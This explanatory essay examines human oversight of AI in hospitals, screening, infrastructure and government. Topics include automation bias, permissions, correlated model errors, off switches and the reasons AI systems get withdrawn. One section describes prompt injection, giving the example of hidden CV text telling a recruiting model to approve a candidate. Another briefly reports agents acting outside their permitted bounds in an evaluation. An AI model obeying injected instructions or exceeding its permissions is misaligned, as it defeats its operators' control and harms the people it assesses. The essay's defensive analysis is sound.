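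A missing alert can mislead reviewers as badly as a wrong one. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and left unmarked. The readers detected a median of 71% of these cancers without the AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in these images when they used the AI.

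The same readers made fewer errors of the opposite kind when they used the AI. On 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. Unlike a missed cancer, a false mark gives the reader a spot to check. The study is small, and every reader did the unaided round first, so the order could explain some of the change. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advise suppliers to reduce missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false marks, but to do so without adding marks. That is hard to do with the same software, because the easy way to miss fewer cancers is to mark more spots. Readers already spent 34 seconds on a case with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds on a case with none.

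People defer to other people too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A junior doctor may be no better at checking a consultant's diagnosis than an AI's.

### Time and blame

Checking an AI's output properly can take as long as the work the AI was meant to save. In August 2026, Bodanki, Capone and colleagues posted a preprint evaluating Epic IP Insights, a program that summarises patients' records, across seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they used another AI program to split 671 summaries into 40,452 details, and it flagged 11.79% of them as invented. That is about 60 details per summary, with about seven flagged. Epic IP Insights had also used only 5.8% of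 the available notes on average. Doctors agreed with the AI that did the flagging on 97% of details, but they checked only five summaries.

Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the program easy to use and 45.9% felt comfortable relying on it with little verification. The second figure looks like a warning, because nearly half were willing to rely on a text with several invented details after hardly checking it. Yesil Science instead takes the figure as a sign of scepticism. Checking properly is unattractive because, at half a minute per detail, one summary would take half an hour, and a doctor would also have to read the other 94% of the notes to find out what the summary had left out.

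Reviewers skip even easy checks when they have many to do and face no penalty for skipping them. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (Cao, 2026) describes an examination of 300 papers submitted to the 2026 ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. At least 50 contained invented citations, though each had passed three to five expert reviewers. Looking up a citation takes a minute or two, so the reviewers could have caught them. Cao says lawyers do check the citations in AI-written briefs because courts have punished colleagues who didn't.

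Penalties can also encourage reviewers to agree with the AI. Suppose software rates a patient as high-risk and the doctor sends her home. If she dies, the record shows that he ignored a warning. If he admits her unnecessarily, hardly anyone will ask why. Sánchez points out that a doctor can be held liable for following wrong advice or for rejecting right advice. But a doctor who agreed with the software can at least say that he followed its recommendation. It is uncertain how much this matters in practice, because experiments rarely attach penalties to reviewers' decisions.

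Training doesn't remove these pressures. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. One group received sound advice, and the other received advice with deliberate, serious errors in three of the cases. The doctors given the flawed advice reasoned significantly worse. The trial had no untrained doctors, so the course may still have helped somewhat. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice was worse than none. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, summarised in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did make that comparison and found that accuracy was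 significantly lower with wrong advice than without AI.

### When a person and an AI do worse than the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. But they did 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The gap was 0.27 in tasks where people chose among fixed options, as most reviewers do.

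Much depends on who was better to begin with. When people alone beat the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI alone beat people, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's, by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one experiment that used the same design and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
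| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

They hypothesize that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference on average.

The hotel reviews also expose a gap in the rule from the previous section, which counts the errors that reviewers catch but not the right answers that they spoil. If r is the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns, the error rate after review is

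p_a(1 − d) + (1 − p_a)r

so review reduces errors only if p_a × d is larger than (1 − p_a) × r. In the fake-review task, the AI got 27 of every 100 reviews wrong. If people corrected 8 of those, they must have spoiled 12 of the 73 right answers to end up at 69. The condition gets stricter as the AI improves. With an AI that errs in 1% of cases and a reviewer who catches half of its errors, the reviewer does more harm than good if she overturns more than one correct answer in 198.

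A medical trial that Sánchez recounts had a similar result. Fifty doctors worked through complex cases with or without access to GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with it and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Today's models are much stronger, so AI will now beat people at more tasks, and on those tasks human review tends to lower accuracy. However, many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled used students or paid online workers, and in almost all of them people made the final choice after seeing the AI's. Only three divided the task in advance so that the person and the AI each did the part they were better at. Those three showed a gain on average, but three experiments are too few to rely on.

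### What a duty of oversight can hide

Lawmakers often respond to unreliable AI by requiring human oversight. The EU's AI Act obliges suppliers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them, and it expects those people to be aware of automation bias. Critics such as the researcher Ben Green argue that such a rule can legitimise a system that nobody really checks. An agency may get permission to use software that is too unreliable to run alone, on the grounds that a caseworker will approve each decision. If the caseworker can't spot the errors, the public bears the risk of an unsupervised system while believing that someone supervises it. The agency can also blame the caseworker when a decision does serious harm.

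Having a doctor in the process shows only that somebody could check the AI's work. Cao's paper nevertheless counts clinical medicine as a field where checking is still intact, because doctors remain involved when AI drafts discharge summaries. Reviewers who see one case at a time also can't detect some faults. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated the model independently. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays, which Sánchez describes, found that the model had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors could not have worked out these rates from seeing the alerts one patient at a time.

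Defenders of human review reply that it works when it is designed for the task, and there is some support for this in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces in which software had wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians, who could look at the trace itself, accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of cases and so rejected it in about three-quarters, a far better rate than in the mammography experiments. Still, about 10% of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. In a trial with real patients, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* found no detectable difference between the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help and those who didn't. That is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have noticed an error.

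### How the Swedish trial divided the work

The best test of the reply is MASAI, a Swedish trial in which a computer randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. With AI, a program called Transpara first gave the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, report how the cancers were spread among the first 40,000 women in the AI group:

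| AI risk score | Mammograms | Radiologists per mammogram | Cancers detected | One cancer per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 1 | 6 | about 5,000 mammograms |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 1 | 30 | 212 mammograms |
| 10 | 2,875 | 2 | 208 | 14 mammograms |

For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious spots, but the radiologists had to read the images before switching the marks on. The program flagged roughly the top 1% as extra-high risk, and the radiologists had instructions to call these women back unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. When the program failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the mammogram as usual.

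*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists in the full trial detected 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 and 765, and the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Screening can find more cancers and still miss dangerous ones, so the trial's main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and the data were consistent with anything from 35% lower to 18% higher. That range excludes the 20% increase that the trial was designed to rule out. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers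 with AI and 73.8% without it, a statistically significant difference.

The AI in this trial was used mainly to set how many people should look at each image, and a radiologist then examined the same evidence the AI had used instead of signing off a finished diagnosis. The radiologists could reject the AI's flags, and they called back only 38.9% of the women it had flagged as extra-high risk. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, they called back 189 of the 490 flagged this way, and 136 of the 189 had cancer. Calling back all 490 would have alarmed 301 more women, although a few of them may have had cancers that nobody has yet reported.

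The arrangement doesn't remove anchoring, because the radiologists could see the risk score from the start. Lång and colleagues wanted the score to influence them, expecting low scores to reduce false alarms and high scores to reduce missed cancers. Anchoring is most dangerous at scores of 1 to 7, where a single reader who knows the risk is low may see 5,000 images for every cancer. The interval cancers suggest that any resulting misses didn't outweigh the gains during the trial. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely too much on the AI once they believe it is safe.

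The results of the trial and the eye-tracking experiment can both be right. Suppose an AI marks nine cancers in ten, and its failure to mark the tenth lowers the reader's detection rate for that cancer from 71% to 39%. This lowers detection across all cancers by about 3 percentage points, which the AI offsets if its marks raise detection of the other nine by 4 points. Taib and colleagues deliberately filled their test with cancers that the AI had missed, while the Swedish radiologists saw such cases at their natural rate.

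MASAI couldn't measure how much the radiologists added, because it had no group whose mammograms were read by AI alone. In another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, the AI alone detected about as many cancers as two radiologists (a ratio of 0.98, with a range of 0.93 to 1.04), according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The radiologists' main contribution to AI-supported screening may therefore be to reject false alarms. The readers in the eye-tracking experiment got better at this when they had the AI's marks.

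### When review counts as a safeguard

A reviewer needs information that doesn't come from the AI. Radiologists have the image and a caseworker may have the claimant's file, but a police officer who treats a face match as proof of identity has nothing to check it against. When the reviewer sees the AI's answer also matters. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, advises radiologists to form their own reading before they open the AI's. ScreenTrustCAD, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, went further: its radiologists didn't see the AI's result when they read the images, and a high AI score could send a case to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it.

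If a person and an AI each miss 20% of cancers when reading separately, and their misses are unrelated, only 4% of cancers will get past both. If the person simply follows the AI, 20% will. Some cancers are hard for everyone to detect, so the true figure for separate readings lies in between. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups that combined people and AI systems did better than either kind alone, because people and AI systems made different errors.

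The time allowed for a check should depend on what the task requires, not on the savings management has promised. If checking a case properly in the invented office means reading the whole file, the 20 euros set aside pays only for a skim, and the office should budget the full 50 euros it costs a person to handle the case.

The reviewer must also be free to overrule the AI, and she isn't if overruling it requires a long form and a supervisor's signature while agreeing takes one click. An office can make the effort more equal by asking for a short reason in both cases. Sánchez supports a similar rule for doctors, who should be able to justify accepting or rejecting a system's advice with a reason other than that the system gave it.

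Finally, the organisation has to measure d, the share of the AI's errors that reviewers catch. Its own records can give an upper limit. If the AI gets 100 of 10,000 cases wrong in a year and reviewers overrule it only 10 times, they caught at most 10% of its errors. For a better estimate, the organisation can plant errors among the real cases, as airports do when software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. Fifty planted errors a year, or one in 200 cases, would be rare enough not to put reviewers on special alert. If reviewers caught 40 of them, d would probably lie between 66% and 90%. The planted errors should include omissions as well as false statements, since what the AI leaves out can also mislead reviewers, and the software must reveal each one before anybody acts on it. The organisation should also check a sample of the cases where reviewers overruled the AI,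 to find out how many right answers they changed to wrong ones.

The office has to repeat the test every year or so, because reviewers can lose the skill to judge a case unaided. An office that can't run the test has no evidence that its check works, and it should set d to zero in the rule. With the weaker AI from the previous section's table, which errs in 4% of cases, that means 400 errors a year, compared with the staff's 300.

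## Which errors can be stopped or undone in time?

If reviewers miss half of an AI system's errors, that half goes out as letters, doses or orders. How much harm these errors do depends on whether people can stop or undo them in time. This control is separate from the system's accuracy.

Take a fault that makes every output wrong from some moment on. The system produces r outputs a day, and each does its harm after h days. After T days, someone notices the fault and cancels everything still pending. The number of people harmed is then

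r × (T − h)

or zero if T is shorter than h. A hospital that sends 200 faulty letters a day and notices after three days has misled 600 patients. If it holds every letter for a day before posting it, it has misled 400. The model's error rate affects how often this happens, but it isn't in the formula. The hospital can reduce the harm with the same model, by sending fewer letters, holding them longer or noticing sooner.

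The formula applies only if somebody can cancel a pending output, which isn't always possible. It also covers only one organisation, though a fault can affect many. An organisation therefore has to ask how quickly an output can cause harm, whether anyone can reverse the harm, how far one fault can spread, and what the system has permission to access or change.

Permissions are the easiest of these to change. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research distinguish what an AI system can technically reach from what it is authorised to do there. For example, an agent may be able to read a social media site without being allowed to post. The researchers recommend removing all access and authority that the task doesn't require. They prefer such limits to rules based on a model's capabilities, because experts disagree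 about which capabilities are dangerous and at what level. But an agent may break a rule that no technical barrier enforces. The independent evaluator METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents had acted outside their permitted bounds during an evaluation the month before.

### From a letter to a missile

| Task | Time until harm | Can anyone undo it? | Reach of one fault | Least access an AI needs to help |
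|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a letter to a patient | Days or weeks | Usually, with a correction | Every patient who gets a letter | Read one record, save a draft |
| Setting a drug infusion | Minutes | Depends on the drug | One patient, or every pump with the same software | Read vital signs, suggest a rate |
| Switching parts of a power grid | Seconds | The switch quickly, a blackout slowly | A region | Read sensor data |
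| Launching nuclear weapons | About half an hour | No | Whole countries | No access to the launch system |

*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) puts the safety boundary between a system that suggests an action and one that carries it out. A letter, for example, is harmless until someone sends it. WakeMed, a hospital group in North Carolina, has stayed on the cautious side of that boundary. Its chief medical information officer told Becker's Hospital Review, in *How do hospitals define 'safe to deploy' for AI?*, that a person had always stood between its AI and the patient.

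Unlike a written draft, a phone call can't be checked before it reaches the patient. The American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026) describes an AI agent at the health system WellSpan that handles more than 140,000 patient calls a month with no clinician present. WellSpan restricts it to safety monitoring and to contacting patients who have missed care, and people review every interaction. At three minutes per call, reviewing them would take 7,000 hours a month, the work of more than 40 full-time staff. If reviewers check a call after it ends, they can't undo what the patient heard, but they can call the patient back.

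When an error causes harm slowly, the extra time to correct it helps only if somebody is looking for it. A letter that wrongly tells a patient her scan was clear can be as deadly as a wrong dose if nobody rechecks the scan.

Staff have minutes to correct an infusion error. The effect of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure, fades soon after a nurse stops it, whereas too much potassium can stop the heart. A fixed limit on the pump's rate helps with both drugs. If a doctor wants 5 millilitres an hour but the AI sets 50, the patient may receive 50 millilitres before a nurse's hourly check. If the pump rejects any rate above 10, he receives at most 10 in that hour. The limit works even if nobody has spotted the AI's mistake, though the smaller overdose may still hurt him.

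Hospitals mostly keep AI away from such settings. Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026), a copy of a Becker's article, reports that the AI agents at UCHealth in Colorado cannot place orders. AI there can prepare a complete order, but a clinician has to click "accept". UCHealth's Richard Zane attributes the limit to regulation, liability and culture rather than to what the models can do. This check can stop errors only if clinicians read the order before accepting it.

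### What the industrial guidance recommends

An operator who opens the wrong switch on a power grid can close it again almost at once, but by then neighbouring lines may have overloaded and disconnected automatically, and restoring power to a region can take hours or days. Because no reviewer can act fast enough to prevent this, the conventional method for the quickest decisions is fixed-rule software, such as a relay that cuts off a line when the current passes a set value.

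The main official advice on AI in such systems is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, wrote with other agencies from the United States and six other countries. The agencies advise operators of power grids, dams, water plants and similar infrastructure to check first whether AI is the best technology for the job and whether an established one already meets the need. They also advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information.

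The agencies are more favourable to AI that only predicts. In their worked example, a system warns of generator failures 30 days ahead. If it is wrong, the operator may replace a part too early, which is expensive but seldom dangerous. The agencies prefer that the plant send data out to such a system, so that it has no standing connection back in. They urge caution with AI that directly influences controls, since a problem can escalate before operators notice.

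For AI-enabled processes, the agencies want a fail-safe that returns control to traditional automation or manual operation. They also say operators should set performance and safety thresholds below which the plant goes back to its non-AI systems, and that emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies warn that staff may lose skills, and suggest training them to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses.

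All of this is voluntary, and the agencies let each operator set its own thresholds. That makes sense because a dam and a substation fail in different ways, but an operator can set a threshold so low that the plant never reaches it.

### Nuclear launch as a control problem

A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between continents, far longer than a grid fault takes to spread. But nobody can call the missile back, so a mistaken launch can't be undone even if someone notices the error within a minute.

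Stix and colleagues say that some uses, including direct control of nuclear weapons, "should be rejected regardless of the potential benefits and safeguards". They explain this only briefly, in a footnote saying that loss of control there would have "critical and absolute consequences". The rest of their paper gives more of an argument. Even if researchers could make AI systems pursue exactly the goals people intend, ordinary malfunctions would still occur. People often learn of a malfunction only when it happens, so no one can show in advance that a system will never have one.

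A government might still want automatic retaliation so that an enemy can't escape it by killing the country's leaders first. An AI might also judge a false warning better than a frightened officer would, so the AI's q in the rule from the second section could be lower than the chance that people launch by mistake.

But nobody could find that out safely. People have controlled nuclear weapons for about 80 years without a mistaken launch, which shows, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance of one has been below about 4%. To show even that much for an AI, a government would have to give it real weapons for 80 years. Simulated warnings would help, but they can include only situations that somebody has imagined. The case for refusal is that one failure would be unbearable and the only full test is to risk it, so it holds even if AI is no worse than people.

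The refusal covers the launch itself, not every use of AI by a nuclear force. Stix and colleagues similarly distinguish a military system that transliterates archive documents from one that takes part in targeting.

### When everyone uses the same model

A fault spreads furthest when many organisations depend on the same system. Suppose each of 100 hospitals has a 5% chance of mishandling a new kind of case. If they judge separately, about five will get it wrong, and the chance that more than 15 will is below 1 in 10,000. If they all use the same model, there is a 5% chance that all 100 will get it wrong. The average is five in both situations, but when only five hospitals fail, the other 95 can notice the difference and take their patients, which is impossible when all 100 fail.

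Partial dependence matters too. If n hospitals each err with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the standard deviation of the number that err is

√( n p (1 − p) [1 + (n − 1)ρ] )

If each of 100 hospitals has a 5% chance of making an error, the standard deviation of the number that err is 2.2 when the errors are unrelated and 21.8 when they are identical. A correlation of 0.1 raises it from 2.2 to 7.2.

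*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) treats institutions that share a model as the extreme case, in which errors are perfectly correlated. Sharing a model may still be a sensible choice for each institution. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to every user yet leave society worse off than independent judges who are individually less accurate. Updates add to the danger because a supplier can change the model overnight at every hospital that uses it.

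Buying from different suppliers may do little to prevent shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. On another dataset, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more, but the more accurate models also shared more errors even when different companies had built them. People would share some wrong answers too, since question writers choose tempting ones, so the comparison with random choice makes the models' agreement look more unusual than it is. Newer models may also behave differently. Still, a hospital can't assume that another company's product will be right where its own is wrong.

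In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) defend the shared use of one algorithm, mainly in hiring, where critics fear it will shut the same person out of every job. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will go without one however many algorithms are used. For example, if two firms each hire one of three candidates and nothing is known about the rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of being left out, whether the firms share one ranking or use two separate ones. A single algorithm may also make discrimination easier to detect. They accept that using one algorithm wastes the "wisdom of crowds", but note that a single system could combine many algorithms, if that proves practical.

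Their reply works for jobs because when one candidate is rejected, another gets the job, but it doesn't apply to drug doses. If a shared model gives every diabetic patient too much insulin, no other patient benefits. Their point about detection does apply, because if someone notices the fault, one correction can reach every hospital as quickly as the fault did.

### Inputs that carry instructions

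The faults so far have been accidents, but an outsider can also cause one deliberately by hiding instructions in material that a language model reads. This is called prompt injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may follow it.

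The cause is that a language model receives its owner's instructions and the candidate's CV as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. It has no built-in separation between text to follow and text to assess. Developers can mark the CV as data or train the model to prioritize its owner's instructions, which makes an attack harder but not impossible. David C tells buyers to beware of products marketed as stopping prompt injection altogether.

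The advice is to assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and to limit what it can do. When a model reads material from an outsider, it should have no more privileges than that outsider. While reading a patient's email, for example, an AI shouldn't be able to open other patients' records. Conventional software, not another language model, should enforce the limit. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C concludes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". By that test, an LLM could be acceptable for drafting a letter but not for switching a power grid in response to incoming messages.

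Prompt injection makes ordinary test results less reassuring. An error rate of one in 10,000 applies to inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker who finds an input that triggers the error can send it repeatedly, and to every organisation that uses the same model.

### Ordinary software and people fail too

A sceptic could reply that none of this is peculiar to AI. Conventional software has failed just as fast and as widely. Faulty trading software nearly bankrupted the American firm Knight Capital in under an hour in 2012, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. Conventional faults can also go unnoticed. In August 2003, an alarm program at an Ohio utility stopped working, and the operators didn't notice for more than an hour. The blackout that followed left about 50 million people without power. People can also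 make the same mistake together, as when a whole profession follows bad advice for years.

The sceptic is right that speed and scale are reasons to control any automatic system, with or without AI. CrowdStrike's customers had the same problem of shared failure as hospitals that share a model. But conventional software differs from AI in how well people can repair a fault and confirm that the repair worked. Engineers took weeks to trace the Ohio failure to a particular flaw in the code, but the supplier could then correct it. David C makes the same contrast with SQL injection, an older attack in which a website's database treats a visitor's text as a command. Programmers can prevent it by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never runs the text. Most of them began doing so only after a decade of break-ins, but the attack is now rare.

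A language model has no equivalent line of code to correct. Its developer can retrain it until it handles the known bad cases properly, but can't list the other inputs that would cause the same error. People are no easier to inspect, but a clerk who misunderstands a rule gets only her own cases wrong. An AI can make errors that are as hard to predict as a person's, and make them at the speed of software. This is a reason to put fixed limits around it, like the pump's maximum rate, because engineers can test those limits thoroughly even when they can't test the model thoroughly.

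### Designing the off switch first

An off switch shortens T, the time a fault keeps running. *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems* (Bruce, 2026) reported in September that hospital IT leaders now design the switch before they launch an AI tool. One of them is Hasan Ahmad, a doctor at Parkview Health in Indiana. In an interview summarised in SeamlessMD's *Parkview's ACMIO Dr. Hasan Ahmad*, he recommends that before anyone uses a tool, the hospital decide who owns it and which numbers will count as success and failure. Later, a signed contract, an enthusiastic colleague and the money already spent make the tool much harder to remove. He also wants the contract to require the supplier to provide monitoring data, because a hospital that waits for complaints will notice a fault late.

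Ahmad's evidence comes from the ordinary pop-up alerts in patients' records. One alert had appeared 94,000 times in six months, and staff had acted on it 1% of the time. He observes that nobody gets into trouble over an alert that appears too often, but anyone who turns one off imagines the worst case. Parkview gave a single committee the authority to retire alerts and reduced the number that interrupt staff by about a quarter. Ahmad reports that nothing bad happened. This is one hospital group's account of its own work, given on a software supplier's podcast. But the lesson about authority probably applies to AI as well, since a nurse on duty at night may not switch a tool off if she isn't sure she is allowed to.

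UCHealth starts its AI agents in a shadow mode, lets them "earn" autonomy once they prove accurate, and has an immediate off switch. Accuracy alone is a poor reason to extend permissions, because a good record in shadow mode doesn't show how quickly staff would notice a fault or whether they could undo it. A hospital could test this by planting a harmless fault on a quiet afternoon and timing how long staff take to find it, stop the system and recall what it has sent.

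Switching off an AI can be dangerous if there is no safe fallback. If a hospital stops its letter-writing system, patients wait a little longer for their letters, but if it stops an AI that controls a noradrenaline infusion and the pump stops too, the patient's blood pressure may collapse. The pump should instead hold the last safe rate and alert a nurse.

An off switch also works only on the organisation's own systems. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish agents that one organisation governs, agents that several organisations run under agreed rules, and agents on the open internet. In each successive category, more of the controls are beyond any single organisation's reach. If a hospital's agent has already asked an insurer's agent to approve a treatment, turning off the hospital's agent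 doesn't withdraw the request. The two organisations need to have agreed who cancels it, and on the open internet there may be no one to make such an agreement with.

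## Why do organisations stop using AI they have already deployed?

Many organisations have switched off an AI system, intending to stop using it permanently. Their decisions would be strong evidence about which tasks to keep free of AI if they were made because people or fixed rules handled the task more safely. Three studies have collected such withdrawals across sectors. Some of the organisations did withdraw AI on those safety grounds, but many others were under pressure from the press or a court, or never explained their decision.

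### Sixty-one government systems

In *Automating Public Services* (2022), Redden, Brand and colleagues looked for automated decision systems that governments had cancelled or paused in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States. During 2020 they asked researchers and civil society groups for examples and searched news reports and official documents. They found 61 systems, 33 of them in North America, and studied 12 in depth. The table shows how often each factor influenced the decision to cancel or pause a system.

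| Factor | Systems | Share of the 61 |
|---|---|---|
| The agency doubted that the system was effective | 31 | 51% |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 | 43% |
| Critical media investigation | 24 | 39% |
| Legal action | 19 | 31% |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 | 21% |
| Critical government review | 12 | 20% |
| Political intervention | 8 | 13% |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 | 10% |
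| Other | 5 | 8% |
| The supplier stopped offering the system | 3 | 5% |

The counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system, so only a few of these systems ended for a single reason. The most common factor, doubt about effectiveness, comes closest to a judgment that AI was the wrong choice. But an agency can conclude that its software works badly without checking whether its staff would do better.

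Of the 61 cases, governments stopped 31 systems after putting them into use, nine after a pilot and three during development. The other 18 were pre-emptive bans or moratoriums, in places that may never have used the technology. Bans also raise the count for legal action, since nine of those 19 cases were city councils outlawing facial recognition or predictive policing. A government review or legal challenge helped end 18 of the 31 systems in use, and 17 of the 31 had attracted critical press coverage.

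The study also covers any technical system that helps or replaces human decision-making, not just AI. Australia's "robodebt" scheme, for example, sent people thousands of wrong debt notices over nearly four years. It used fixed rules to compare income records, so its failure is evidence against careless automation but not against AI in particular.

### How a campaign ends a system

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on how withdrawals happen. The researchers built timelines of 40 public campaigns against harmful algorithms, again including some with hand-written rules. In 24 cases an organisation had abandoned the system. The researchers chose cases for their variety and good documentation, and stopped adding them when new ones brought no new themes, so these figures don't show how often such campaigns succeed.

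They divide a campaign into six stages:

1. **Discovery.** People learn that a system exists, or that it does harm. Pittsburgh had tried out predictive policing for over a year before a public report revealed it.
2. **Diagnosis.** Critics collect evidence. In Missouri, home-care nurses helped legal aid groups and researchers estimate how a proposed algorithm would affect 1,200 patients.
3. **Dissemination.** The critics take their case to the public, often through the press.
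4. **Dialogue.** The owner responds, sometimes by denying the harm and later retracting the denial.
5. **Decision.** The owner, a court or a lawmaker decides whether to repair the system, abandon it or leave it as it is.
6. **Death.** The organisation stops using the system, and the people it harmed may seek redress.

Stages can repeat, and some campaigns skip one or more of them.

How long it takes to stop using a system depends heavily on who can see it. Consumer products were withdrawn faster than software that governments used on people who didn't know about it. Stand-alone chatbots were also easier to drop than algorithms on which other work depended. When courts struck down software that assessed people's eligibility for care, officials had to train human assessors in a hurry. Court cases took years, and in Idaho the lawyers for people receiving home care spent 2,000 hours and more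 than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement.

A system can therefore stay in use because the people it harms don't know about it or can't afford to fight it. Hidden systems that harm poor or isolated people are probably under-represented among the withdrawals, even if they do more harm than the chatbots that are withdrawn within days.

### Why outsiders and insiders report different reasons

In *To Build or Not to Build?*, Chappidi and Singh (2026) looked for abandoned AI systems in AIAAIC, a public database of AI incidents and controversies that had 2,109 entries in October 2025. They found 143 entries in which the organisation's recorded response included words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal". After removing those that didn't involve AI or didn't end in abandonment, they had 91 cases from 2016 to 2025. In 77 of these (85%), the organisation dropped the system after deploying it.

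Chappidi and Singh also surveyed people who commission, build or monitor AI. The 28 eligible respondents described 12 abandoned projects and five that they thought their organisation should have abandoned but didn't. The next table combines all 17 projects.

| Cause | 91 incident cases | 17 survey cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from stakeholders | 45 | 8 |
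| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Development problems | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational causes | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of resources | 4 | 9 |

These counts come from the paper's summary table. The paper's text gives slightly different counts for the incident cases: 48 for feedback, 38 for legal concerns, 26 for development problems and 3 for organisational causes. The four most common causes rank in the same order in both.

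Ethical concerns dominate the first column partly because the database exists to record harm. About half of the 81 cases involved bias and about half involved privacy. Journalists and campaigners can see such harms from outside an organisation, but they seldom see its internal discussions about budgets. Practitioners, who do see these discussions, reported missing data, unclear measures of success, weak support from managers and tools that were cheaper to buy than to build.

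The survey can't show that these are also the usual reasons for dropping AI already in use, because only one of the 12 abandoned projects, a chatbot for people applying for public assistance, ended at the deployment stage. The two columns may differ because they mostly describe different points in a system's life. More usefully, the survey found that few respondents had any formal process for deciding whether to build the system at all. Two of the abandoned projects lacked good ground truth, yet one ended only during model retraining and the other only during evaluation.

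A published reason may also be incomplete. When Stanford took its language model Alpaca offline, critics had complained about misinformation, but the university's spokesperson mentioned only the cost of running it. A researcher who relied on that statement would have recorded cost as the reason.

### Withdrawals that nobody reports

American federal agencies provide a rare view of quieter withdrawals, because most of them must list their uses of AI every year. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, the 2025 lists contained about 3,600 uses, of which roughly 9% were retired. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a retired use as one that the agency listed the year before and has since stopped developing or using. The roughly 320 retired uses are therefore better compared with the roughly 2,130 on the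 previous year's lists, which gives a rate of about 15%.

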